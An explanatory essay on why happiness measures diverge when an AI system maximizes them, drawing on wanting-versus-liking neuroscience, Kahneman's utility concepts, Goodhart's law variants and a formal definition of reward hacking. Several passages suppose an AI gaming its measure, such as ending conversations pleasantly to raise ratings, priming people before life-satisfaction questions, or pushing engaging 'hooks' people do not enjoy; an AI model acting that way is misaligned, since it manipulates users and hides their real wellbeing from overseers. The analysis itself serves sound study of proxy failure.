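# Happiness measures as targets for AI: how they diverge when wanting and liking separate

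## Wanting, liking and learning: the three parts of reward

A happiness measure is a *proxy* for how good a person feels, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Examples include a satisfaction rating, the hours someone spends with a product, a smile in a camera image, a heart rate and a pattern of brain activity. An artificial intelligence (AI) system instructed to make people happy needs at least one proxy as its target, because it can only search for actions that raise something it can observe. The choice of proxy would matter little if they all rose and fell together. In daily life they mostly do, because people seek out what they enjoy, go back to it, smile at it and rate it highly.

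Affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion and pleasure, gives a reason to doubt that this agreement will always hold. Since the late 1980s, Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues have gathered evidence that reward consists of several processes with partly separate brain systems. If they are right, measures of what people pursue and of how they react to what they get may track different things in the same person.

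### Three processes under one word

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, divide reward into wanting, liking and learning. *Wanting*, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and behavior. *Liking*, or hedonic impact, is the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward. *Learning* is the part of reward that predicts what will follow a cue or an action. For example, wanting makes someone stop in the street at the smell of a bakery, liking is their pleasure at the first bite, and learning is how they know that the smell means bread. All three can occur at any moment. Learning goes on throughout, but wanting tends to dominate while a person or animal approaches the reward, and liking tends to dominate during consumption.

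Wanting in this sense differs from conscious desire. A person who says "I want to finish my degree" has a goal in mind and believes that reaching it would be good; incentive salience requires neither. It usually makes conscious desires more urgent, but the two can conflict, as when someone sincerely wishes to stop taking a drug and still feels drawn to it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts the technical words in quotation marks to distinguish them from the everyday ones. Without the marks, "conscious desire" and "felt pleasure" are the safest terms for the everyday senses.

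Two experiments that Berridge reviews show how far behavior can depart from reported feelings. In one, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low to produce any feeling of pleasure or arousal. In the other, researchers flashed happy or angry faces at volunteers too briefly to be seen consciously. The volunteers' mood ratings did not change, but thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, after happy faces than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the reverse effect. Volunteers who were not thirsty showed neither effect.

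### Reading liking from a face

Wanting is fairly easy to observe in an animal, which runs, presses or chews to get what it wants. Liking is harder to observe, because an animal that works for food may be showing either wanting or liking. Berridge's laboratory relied on a method called taste reactivity. It has long been known that babies, on their first day of life, relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. The method builds on this observation, since apes, monkeys, rats and mice make recognizably similar movements. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically, licks to the side of its mouth and licks its paws. A rat that tastes bitter quinine gapes, shakes its head and flails its forelimbs.

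In *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, Wyvell and Berridge (2000) used a version of the test in which a surgeon implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's mouth. A pump delivers one milliliter of solution over a minute while cameras film the rat through a transparent floor, and an observer who does not know which drug the rat received counts its reactions in slow motion. Because the tube delivers the solution without any effort from the rat, the count does not depend on whether the rat would have gone to fetch it.

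The basic circuitry for these faces is in the brainstem, but Berridge and Kringelbach point out that the forebrain strongly controls it. The same sugar draws more liking reactions from a hungry rat than from a sated one, and learned preferences and aversions also change the reaction. Human ratings of how pleasant a food tastes change similarly with hunger. The reactions therefore depend on how much the animal currently values a taste as well as how sweet it is, so they are more than reflexes.

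They cannot settle whether the rat feels anything. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for mapping fear circuits in rats, now holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that verbal report is the best evidence for one, and that science cannot determine whether animals have them. Berridge answers that nobody can be certain about another adult's feelings either, and that people asked to explain their feelings often construct a plausible story instead of reporting the reaction itself. This disagreement matters less for the experiments below than it first appears, because their claims are about liking in the technical sense, an objective reaction that may or may not come with felt pleasure.

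### What dopamine does and does not do

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release into the nucleus accumbens and the neighboring striatum, regions deep in the forebrain. In the 1980s most researchers thought it was the brain's pleasure signal. Roy Wise, the neuroscientist who gave this view its best-known form, had found that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food, as though it no longer gave them pleasure. But an animal might also stop because it no longer wants the food, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right just by counting how often it presses a lever.

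Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used rats' facial reactions to separate wanting from liking. They injected a toxin that kills dopamine cells, removing up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the accumbens and striatum. Rats with this much damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless fed artificially. Their facial reactions to sugar and quinine were still normal, though sugar should have drawn no reaction if dopamine produced pleasure. Two further tests checked whether these reactions were just leftover reflexes. Taste-aversion training, which pairs a flavor with something bad, still taught the rats to find a taste unpleasant. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats without acting through dopamine, raised their liking reactions as much as it normally would. Wise had already given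 up his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

The review *Dopamine in the Brain* describes how a team outside Berridge's group reached a similar conclusion with mice that cannot make dopamine. The team gave the mice caffeine to get them moving, and the mice learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. They showed what they had learned only on a later day, after a drug had restored their dopamine. They could like food and learn about it without dopamine, but they needed dopamine to go and get it.

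Raising dopamine should then increase wanting and leave liking unchanged. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested this in mice with a mutation that leaves only a tenth of the protein that clears released dopamine. The mutation raises the dopamine level between cells by 70 percent. The mice had to run down an alley to reach a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused about once per trial instead of about fifteen times, and turned back a fifth as often. They went to the food more directly but ran no faster once the experimenters subtracted pauses and detours.

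The same strains then drank sugar water at three concentrations while a camera recorded their faces. All the mice showed more liking reactions to sweeter solutions, so the method could detect differences in pleasantness. The mutants showed no more liking reactions than ordinary mice at any concentration, and slightly fewer at the strongest.

Peciña and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the runway result. The mutants also learned the task in fewer trials, so better learning might explain part of their eagerness, and a mutation present from birth can alter a brain in many ways besides raising dopamine. Three years earlier, Wyvell and Berridge's study had ruled out most of the learning explanation. They first trained rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. Separately, with the levers locked, they taught the rats that a 30-second light meant free sugar. On test days they injected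 amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the accumbens and left the rats with the levers. Pressing never produced sugar, and the light came on at intervals regardless of what the rats did, so any increase in pressing had to come from the pull of the light itself.

Rats given amphetamine pressed the sugar lever nearly four times as much with the light on as without it. Pressing fell back when the light went off, and pressing on the second lever did not jump in this way. If the rats had simply come to expect better sugar, they would have had the same reason to press when the light was off. In a separate group, the same doses did not increase liking reactions to a mixture of sugar and quinine and, if anything, slightly reduced them. Morphine injected at a similar spot raises both wanting and liking, which shows that the method can detect an increase in liking.

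Some researchers accept these results but don't describe them as wanting. The psychologist John Salamone and his colleagues found that when food is freely available, changing a rat's dopamine does not change which food it prefers. When the preferred food takes effort to get, more dopamine makes the rat work harder for it. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review built around energy expenditure, contrasts this finding with the idea that dopamine makes favorite foods more attractive. On that reading, dopamine controls how much effort an animal will make rather than how strongly a reward attracts it. The two readings make different predictions about free choices. A general willingness to make an effort also has trouble explaining Wyvell and Berridge's results, because the drug's large effect on the sugar lever came and went with the light. For measurement, what matters is that on both readings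 effort can rise with no rise in pleasure.

### Wanting without new learning

The remaining experiment separates wanting from learning. The simplest models of reward learning give each cue a stored value V, which changes only through experience:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

Here r is how good the outcome was this time, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the animal learns. A cue that has always been followed by something unpleasant has a negative V, and it keeps that value until the animal experiences a better outcome.

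Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage with its own sound, a pump squirted a solution about three times saltier than seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came with sugar, and another came with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. One night the experimenters gave the rats two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these laboratory animals had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without salt or sugar.

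The first time the salt lever appeared after the rats became short of sodium, they approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had only ever found the salt disgusting, so no new r could have changed V. The sugar lever was as attractive as before, and the lever that predicted nothing still did not interest them. A protein that marks recent activity in nerve cells rose most in the accumbens of rats that had both the lever and the salt appetite, and less in rats that had the appetite alone. Once the rats' sodium had recovered, the lever became much less attractive, although they had not received the Dead Sea solution again.

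Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain computes wanting afresh at each encounter, by combining what the animal has learned about a cue with its current bodily state. The result is strong evidence against the idea that wanting is just a stored record of past pleasure, but weaker evidence against richer accounts of learning. A rat that has learned "this lever means salt", and not merely "this lever is bad", could in principle work out that salt is now worth having. Some learning is necessary in any case, because the lever that predicted nothing did not become more attractive when the rats developed a salt appetite.

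Wanting and liking reversed together in this experiment, so it does not separate the two. Wanting reversed before the rats had tasted the improved reward. In the new state, more than 80 percent of the rats made liking faces at the lever itself, and when the salt solution arrived, it drew about 40 times as many liking reactions as on any earlier day.

### Evidence from people, and two objections

Similar findings began to appear in humans from about 2000. Berridge reports that drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that reduce dopamine release lower people's ratings of how much more food, cocaine or heroin they want, but not their ratings of how much they like it. L-DOPA, a medicine that the body converts into dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. The dopamine surges that amphetamine and L-DOPA produce correlate with how much people want more of the drug, but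 only poorly with how much they like it.

Ferreri and colleagues reported in 2019 that a dopamine precursor (L-DOPA is one) increased the pleasure people took in music, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that dopamine drives only wanting. One possible reply is that ratings mix wanting and liking: a listener whom dopamine has made more eager for the next phrase may report that eagerness as enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach do hold that framing, and people's theories about how they ought to feel, can distort ratings of liking. But if ratings are too unreliable to count when dopamine raises pleasure, they are also weak evidence when dopamine fails to raise it, and much of the human case for the claim rests on those failures. Berridge and Kringelbach also can't easily treat music as a special kind of pleasure, since they argue that food, sex, drugs and music draw on largely overlapping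 brain systems. The separation of wanting and liking is therefore best established for simple sensory rewards in animals, and less secure for the complex pleasures people usually mean when they talk about happiness.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects to the framework itself. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, proposes that one specification of reward lies behind both motivation and emotion. Genes define perhaps a hundred basic rewards and punishers, such as a sweet taste, a gentle touch or pain. A motivational state is one of acting to obtain an expected reward, and an emotional state follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. On this account, wanting and liking are the same value before and after the reward is delivered. When an animal has eaten a food until it is full, it stops both enjoying the food and working for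 it on the very next offer. Rolls regards wanting without liking as abnormal and often the result of artificial interference with the dopamine system.

Rolls also explains pursuit without pleasure as habit. Once an action is thoroughly habitual, the sight of the cue triggers it directly, even after the reward has lost its value. This explains a good deal of ordinary behavior, such as opening an app without expecting to enjoy it, but not the salt experiment, where the rats had no habit of approaching the lever and had spent days avoiding it. He is largely right about the evidence on interference, since the toxin, the mutation and the amphetamine were all direct interventions on dopamine.

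Wanting and liking can also separate in illness. Many people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and possibly some with major depression, rate ice cream and other sensory pleasures as normal when they receive them, yet put little value on rewards in general and do little to obtain them. Unmedicated Parkinson's patients have lost dopamine, like the rats that Berridge and Robinson treated with a toxin. Treatment can produce the reverse pattern. Berridge reports that 15 percent or more of Parkinson's patients on newer drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or hobbies, especially at high doses. They do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors lower the dose.

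How often wanting and liking agree outside such cases is a matter of judgment, because the experiments were designed to separate them, not to measure how often they go together. Nobody on either side disputes that they usually agree. Hunger raises both, for example, and a full stomach lowers both. Berridge writes that he and his colleagues took wanting and liking to be two sides of one coin until their own results changed their minds, a mistake that is easy to make only because observers rarely see the two separate.

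## Which part of reward each measure of happiness tracks

Wanting and liking usually agree, so a company can use a happiness measure for years without learning which one it tracks. The difference starts to matter once an AI system maximizes the measure, because the system will increase whatever the measure responds to. The last column of the table gives predictions from the psychology of reward, not observed results.

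| Measure | What it mainly responds to | Time span | Likely result of maximizing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported satisfaction | A reflective judgment that draws on memory and expectation; close to liking only when people answer during or just after the experience | From one episode to a whole life, depending on the question | Experiences that end well and people who give high scores, with little change in how most moments feel |
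| Engagement and choice | Wanting, mixed with habit and learned expectations | Seconds for a click, months for repeated use | Powerful cues and frequent return, whether or not people enjoy what they find |
| Facial expression | Liking and disliking, mixed with social display | Seconds | Many brief smiles, including polite ones |
| Physiological signals, such as heart rate and sweating | Arousal, which is none of the three components and rises with eagerness, delight and fear | Seconds to minutes | Excitement of any kind, pleasant or frightening |
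| Neural markers | Wanting or liking, depending on the brain region and the moment | Seconds | Whatever activates the chosen region, which may be craving without pleasure |

None of the five mainly tracks learning, although what people have learned to expect influences most of them.

### Decision, experienced and remembered utility

Economists ran into a similar problem with the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used it to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it for the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, which they infer from the choices themselves. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call Bentham's version experienced utility and the modern version decision utility. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he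 has no preference between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

Economists who leave experienced utility out usually argue that nobody can measure feelings, and that rational people's choices reveal them anyway. Kahneman and colleagues reply that pleasure and pain are no more private than loudness or warmth, which psychologists routinely measure through ratings. Their basic unit is instant utility, meaning how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. To find the total for a longer episode, they add up the moments:

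Total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, with zero as the neutral point, and v is a function that converts the ratings into amounts that can sensibly be added. The formula follows from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part raises it. Under these conditions, ten minutes of mild pain are worse than five minutes of the same pain.

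Memory works differently. Remembered utility, a person's judgment of an episode after it is over, mostly follows a much simpler rule:

Remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

People's memory of an experience tracks its most intense moment, the peak, and its end, and its duration hardly counts. In one of the studies that Kahneman and colleagues review, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of the peak and the end correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure, while its length correlated at only 0.03. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and the half with the longer procedure remembered it more favorably.

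Memory also influences what people choose next. In another experiment, 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When they chose which trial to repeat, 69 percent picked the longer one, although it involved more pain in total. Of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in pain at the end, 17 chose it.

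An AI system trained on ratings given after a conversation could exploit the same rule by ending a tedious exchange pleasantly. But the rule may not hold for every kind of experience. Kahneman and colleagues point out that their volunteers were passive, and that the episodes were short and never mixed pleasure with displeasure.

### Where the utilities match wanting and liking

*Decision utility, the brain, and pursuit of hedonic goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) connects these terms to research on reward. Experienced utility corresponds to liking, and wanting is a form of decision utility. The paper also uses Kahneman's term predicted utility for how much someone expects to like an outcome. People base this expectation largely on remembered utility, so prediction and memory are both closest to learning.

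Wanting matches decision utility only loosely because conscious goals and expectations also drive choices. In Wyvell and Berridge's experiment, amphetamine increased the pressing that the sugar cue triggered but not the steady pressing between cues, which Berridge and Aldridge attribute to the rats' ordinary expectation of sugar. A simple count of presses, or of visits to a website, combines behavior driven by wanting with behavior driven by expectation.

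Experienced utility is broader than liking in the technical sense because it includes feelings that aren't reactions to receiving a reward, such as worry, boredom and embarrassment at a memory. It is also narrower in that it covers only what a person feels, whereas a liking reaction may occur without conscious pleasure.

Still, the combined vocabulary helps to separate two reasons why people pursue things they turn out not to enjoy. Sometimes they wrongly expected to enjoy them, as when someone orders a dish that sounded better than it tastes. Berridge and Aldridge regard this as a mistake and reserve the word "irrational" for cases where decision utility exceeds predicted utility, so that people pursue something more strongly than their own expectations justify. Better information could help the diner, but it would do little for someone who keeps scrolling for another hour despite expecting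 not to enjoy it.

Berridge and Aldridge's human evidence for wanting without liking comes from patients with electrodes in the brain. In the 1960s, a young man known as B-19 repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate his own brain and protested when his doctors took it away. A woman whose case doctors described in 1986 stimulated herself throughout the day at the worst point, neglecting her hygiene and her family, while feeling erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst. Berridge and Aldridge argue that the electrodes produced wanting with little or no liking, but the records are too thin to settle the question. B-19's own doctor wrote that the stimulation caused "feelings of pleasure", and Berridge and Aldridge rely on the fact that no quotation from B-19 himself says so. It is also unclear whether the electrodes raised the patients' expectations of pleasure along with their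 wanting.

### Momentary feeling and life evaluation

Researchers measure momentary feeling by prompting people at intervals to record how they feel, or by asking them to go through the previous day episode by episode. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider this second technique, the day reconstruction method, as an alternative to asking people what they would prefer. To measure life evaluation, researchers ask questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" People answer by comparing their lives with a standard, which might be their earlier hopes, their neighbors' lives or their idea of a good life.

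A life evaluation is not liking, wanting or learning, the three components of reward. When people evaluate their lives, they receive no reward to like, in the technical sense, and no cue pulls them toward anything. Learning supplies some of the memories they draw on, but their answer does not predict what will follow a cue or an action. Life evaluation and momentary feeling can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A junior doctor may have mostly exhausting days and be deeply satisfied with her life, while someone with comfortable days may think he is wasting his.

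Kahneman and Sugden note that when people forecast their future feelings, they exaggerate the importance of whatever currently has their attention (a "focusing illusion") and underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances. If the illusion also affects life evaluations, an AI trained to raise those scores could do so just by reminding people of something that is going well before asking the question.

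Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility the relevant standard. Developers would have to make the same judgment when choosing a target, because measurement can't establish whether momentary feeling is a truer measure of happiness than life evaluation.

### Laboratory tests in people

If wanting and liking are separable in people, a good test should measure each without the other. *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool, Sennwald and colleagues, 2016) examines how researchers tried to do this in 84 publications from January 1990 to April 2015. The animal experiments suggest measuring wanting as the effort a person makes after seeing a cue and before getting the reward, and measuring liking while the person consumes the reward or immediately afterward.

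Researchers used a single rating question for 37 percent of the wanting measures and 49 percent of the liking measures. Only about 16 percent of the wanting measures recorded effort or willingness to work or pay. About 3 percent of the liking measures recorded facial muscle activity, the closest human equivalent of a rat's reaction to sugar. Other researchers scanned people's brains or asked them to choose between rewards.

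Some of these methods have been used to measure both wanting and liking. Preferences and choices made up about 12 percent of the measures of each, so the same kind of task counted as wanting in one study and as liking in another. Pool and colleagues think choice is closer to wanting. In one study, a reflex of the muscle behind the ear counted as wanting when a symbol announced a picture of food and as liking when the picture appeared. Researchers therefore need to know what was happening when a bodily signal occurred before they can interpret it.

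In more than 47 percent of the studies of liking, researchers never presented the reward and instead asked people to remember or imagine how much they liked it. Pool and colleagues argue that such questions measure expected pleasantness, which they regard as the main source of confusion in the field. Expected pleasantness comes from memories of past pleasure and drives conscious desire. Asking "how much do you want this?" or "how much would you like this?" before a meal tends to measure it. Since both answers draw on the same memories, they will usually agree even if the underlying wanting and liking differ.

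Clinical questionnaires have the same weakness. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) write in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* that the widely used Snaith-Hamilton scale covers only the pleasure side of reward, with statements such as "I would enjoy my favorite television or radio program". By Pool and colleagues' reasoning, people who respond to that statement are predicting their pleasure. The difference between predicted and felt pleasure may matter in depression, since Rømer Thomsen and colleagues suggest that some patients still react normally to pleasures as they happen but rate them low when looking back or ahead.

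Other researchers have used timed sorting tasks to avoid self-report. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures with two keys. Researchers infer an attitude from how much faster people respond when, say, flowers share a key with positive words. *Implicit measures of "wanting" and "liking" in humans* (2015) reviews versions adapted to drug use. The theory predicts that heavy users will score higher on wanting but not on liking, and the results were mixed. In *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues report that scores on the standard test correlate only weakly with behavior, at 0.27 in one meta-analysis and 0.14 in another. One of their explanations is that the test captures liking, while wanting often drives behavior. They also show that people can take shortcuts in the sorting task that distort their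 scores, so the weak correlation is not good evidence for a split between wanting and liking.

Brain scans and drug studies give a little more support. *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, a scanning study, found that activity toward the middle of the prefrontal cortex tracked ratings of wanting, while a separate prefrontal area and a region toward the back of the brain tracked ratings of liking. But a marker found by matching brain activity to ratings has the same ambiguities as the ratings. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, healthy volunteers gave lower ratings of how much they wanted everyday items after taking naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. This fits the finding that morphine raises both wanting and liking in rats, so a signal linked to opioids would not isolate liking.

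The psychologist Remco Havermans argues that human studies have not shown that their tests separate wanting from liking under the conditions the theory specifies, and he proposes dropping the distinction for food in humans. Pool and colleagues accept much of his criticism of the measurements but reject his proposal. Their best counterexample is an experiment by Pool's group that did not directly interfere with the brain. Stress increased the effort people made for a food odor when its cue appeared, but it did not make the odor more pleasant when they smelled it.

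Parts of the animal method do not transfer well to humans. Human faces give no clear signal of sensory pleasure, and the muscle that draws the brows together is a better guide to dislike. Human wanting also depends on more than hunger or thirst, so Pool and colleagues propose extending the idea of a relevant bodily state to anything that matters to a person at the time, including safety, achievement and belonging to a group. This would explain why a smoker wants a cigarette more among friends who smoke. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can nearly always find a concern that explains what someone pursued, unless the experiment specifies the concern in advance.

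## Why measures that agree in daily life separate when one is maximized

A correlation between two measures of happiness describes the situations in the data, which are mostly ordinary meals, films and conversations. A system that maximizes one measure looks for the situation where that measure is highest. That situation may be unlike any in the data, so the correlation may not hold there.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". A *Goodhart effect* is a weakening of the link between a proxy and its goal once the proxy becomes a target. How much the link weakens depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its target.

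### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds. A *regressional* effect occurs whenever a proxy contains random error:

M = G + noise

Here M is the proxy and G is the goal. Choosing the highest M favors options with a high G, but it also favors options whose M is high partly by luck. Suppose a travel company sends everyone on whichever of several hundred holidays has the best average rating. That holiday is probably good, but its reviewers probably also had good weather, so later guests will on average enjoy it a little less than the rating suggests. It is still the best bet. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore treats this effect as the most benign of the four it describes, and also the hardest to avoid. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the effect does not seem to be what Goodhart's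 original law was about.

Random error is harmless only if very large errors are rare. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce a very weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors sometimes occur, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

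An *extremal* effect arises because very high values of a proxy tend to occur in unusual circumstances. Among people who use a music app for up to two hours a day, those who use it longer may well enjoy it more, but someone who uses it for sixteen hours may be using it because they can't sleep. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the system's behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

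A *causal* effect occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Amused people smile, but a photo app that refuses to unlock until its users smile will record many smiles without amusing them. Picking out the smiling people in existing photos would still tend to find amused people. Garrabrant uses this contrast to identify causal effects, which disappear when a system only selects among situations without intervening in them.

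An *adversarial* effect requires another agent with goals of its own. If a video site pays producers by the hour watched, they have a reason to end every episode on a cliffhanger, whether or not viewers enjoy the series more. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases where the incentive itself causes the problem "cobra effects", after a possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

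### A worked example

Let W be how strongly a person wants an option, and L how much they like it once they receive it. Suppose that across ordinary options, W and L are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An AI system that can observe W but not L chooses among a number of options by picking the one with the highest W.

Among 1,000 ordinary options, the highest W averages about 3.2. The expected L of that option is its W times the correlation, 0.8 × 3.2 ≈ 2.6. The highest L among the options also averages about 3.2, so the system loses little by choosing with W. This shortfall is a regressional effect. Searching more options raises both W and L.

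Now suppose 2 percent of the options are hooks, whose W is 4 units higher than an ordinary option's and whose L is 2 units lower. W and L still correlate at about 0.54 across all the options, so a developer who checked a random sample would conclude that W was a fairly good proxy for L.

| Options searched | Chance of at least one hook | Expected L of the pick, no hooks | Expected L of the pick, 2% hooks |
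|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 3.1 | 0.2 |

With 10 options, there is no hook 82 percent of the time, and the system's pick then has an average L of 1.2. In the other 18 percent of cases it nearly always picks a hook, and the average L is about −1.9. The overall average is about 0.66, so W is still a useful guide. With 1,000 options there are about 20 hooks, and the best of them has a W of about 5.9, far above the best ordinary option. The system then picks a hook practically every time, with an expected L of 0.8 × 1.85 − 2 ≈ −0.5, which is worse for the person than an option chosen at random.

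The table also shows that the harm peaks when the system searches 150 to 200 options, where L is about −1.1, and that L becomes positive again at about 5,000. By then the system is choosing among about a hundred hooks, and the more attractive hooks are also more enjoyable. This recovery depends on the assumption that every hook reduces liking by the same 2 units. If stronger hooks reduced it more, searching more options could keep lowering L.

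How much hooks lower L also determines whether the proxy becomes harmful or merely wasteful. If hooks raised W by 4 and left L unchanged, the pick from 1,000 options would have an expected L of about 1.5, well below 2.6 but much better than a random choice.

In this example the Goodhart effect is extremal, because the usual relation between W and L breaks down where W is very high. It could easily become adversarial. If producers learn that the system rewards W, they will make more hooks, and the share will rise above 2 percent.

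### Why hooks can exist

Goodhart's law does not guarantee that hooks exist. If wanting were just a forecast of liking, learned from experience, a hook could attract people only by misleading them about how much they would enjoy it. Each disappointment would lower the forecast, and after a few tries the hook would stop attracting them.

This safeguard is lost when wanting and liking separate. Wanting has causes of its own, so something can raise it without raising liking, as amphetamine did in rats and some dopamine drugs seem to do in Parkinson's patients. The wanting can persist even after repeated disappointment.

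Most of this evidence comes from drugs and other direct interference with dopamine, which an app or a chatbot cannot do. The experiment with stress and food odors is more relevant because it suggests that a system could raise wanting just by choosing when to present a cue. However, nothing in the experiments suggests that ordinary products have effects anywhere near 4 standard deviations. Liking mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, so the results support the wasteful version of the example better than the harmful one.

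### A proxy inside the brain

The brain may have its own Goodhart problem. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal under optimization. In this account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat tail, so some residents began to breed rats. But the agents need not intend anything. On social media, for example, the agents are videos, which a platform selects by clicks and viewing time.

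In the brain, the agents are neural representations of foods, habits and plans, which compete for neural resources. For diet, the goal is nutrition and health, and the proxy is the reward from sweet and salty tastes. For addiction, the goal is learning, and the proxy is bursts of dopamine. John and colleagues argue that using a proxy always creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal, but that it does so only if nothing counterbalances the pressure. Fullness is one counterbalance to the pressure in diet.

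*It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024), a commentary on the article, applies the idea to consumer goods. Sacco describes dopamine as a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, which is the term r − V(old) in the learning rule given earlier. Sacco argues that drugs and some engineered products amplify dopamine artificially, so the brain overvalues whatever came with the dopamine. The learning rule shows why experience might not correct the mistake. If a product adds a fixed amount D to the error every time, V settles at r + D instead of r, however often the person uses it.

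Sacco links dopamine to learning, whereas Berridge links it mainly to wanting. On either account, people can pursue a product more than its benefits justify. But the goal in Sacco's account is survival and health, not happiness, so a sugary drink can satisfy the brain's proxy and damage health while still giving real pleasure. Sacco also suggests that policymakers should reward wellbeing directly instead of proxies that are easy to exploit. They would still have to measure wellbeing, which raises the same problem.

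### How few proxies are completely safe

Some proxies might be safe however hard a system pushes on them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rare these are in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it collects on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

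J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from policy π to policy π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. (The remaining exception is a true reward that is itself constant.)

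Suppose the best thing an assistant can arrange is an evening with friends, which scores 1 on both wanting and liking, and the worst is an evening of spam calls, which scores 0 on both. A puzzle game scores 0.8 on wanting but only 0.5 on liking. The assistant could also arrange a lottery with a 0.65 chance of the evening with friends and a 0.35 chance of the spam calls, which has an expected score of 0.65 on both measures. A system that maximizes wanting will choose the game over the lottery, although the person would like the lottery better on average. A similar lottery can make the two measures disagree about any option that they place at different points between the best and the worst.

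Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so considering only those does not help. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. They imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no combination with a higher proxy score is worth less to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner together.

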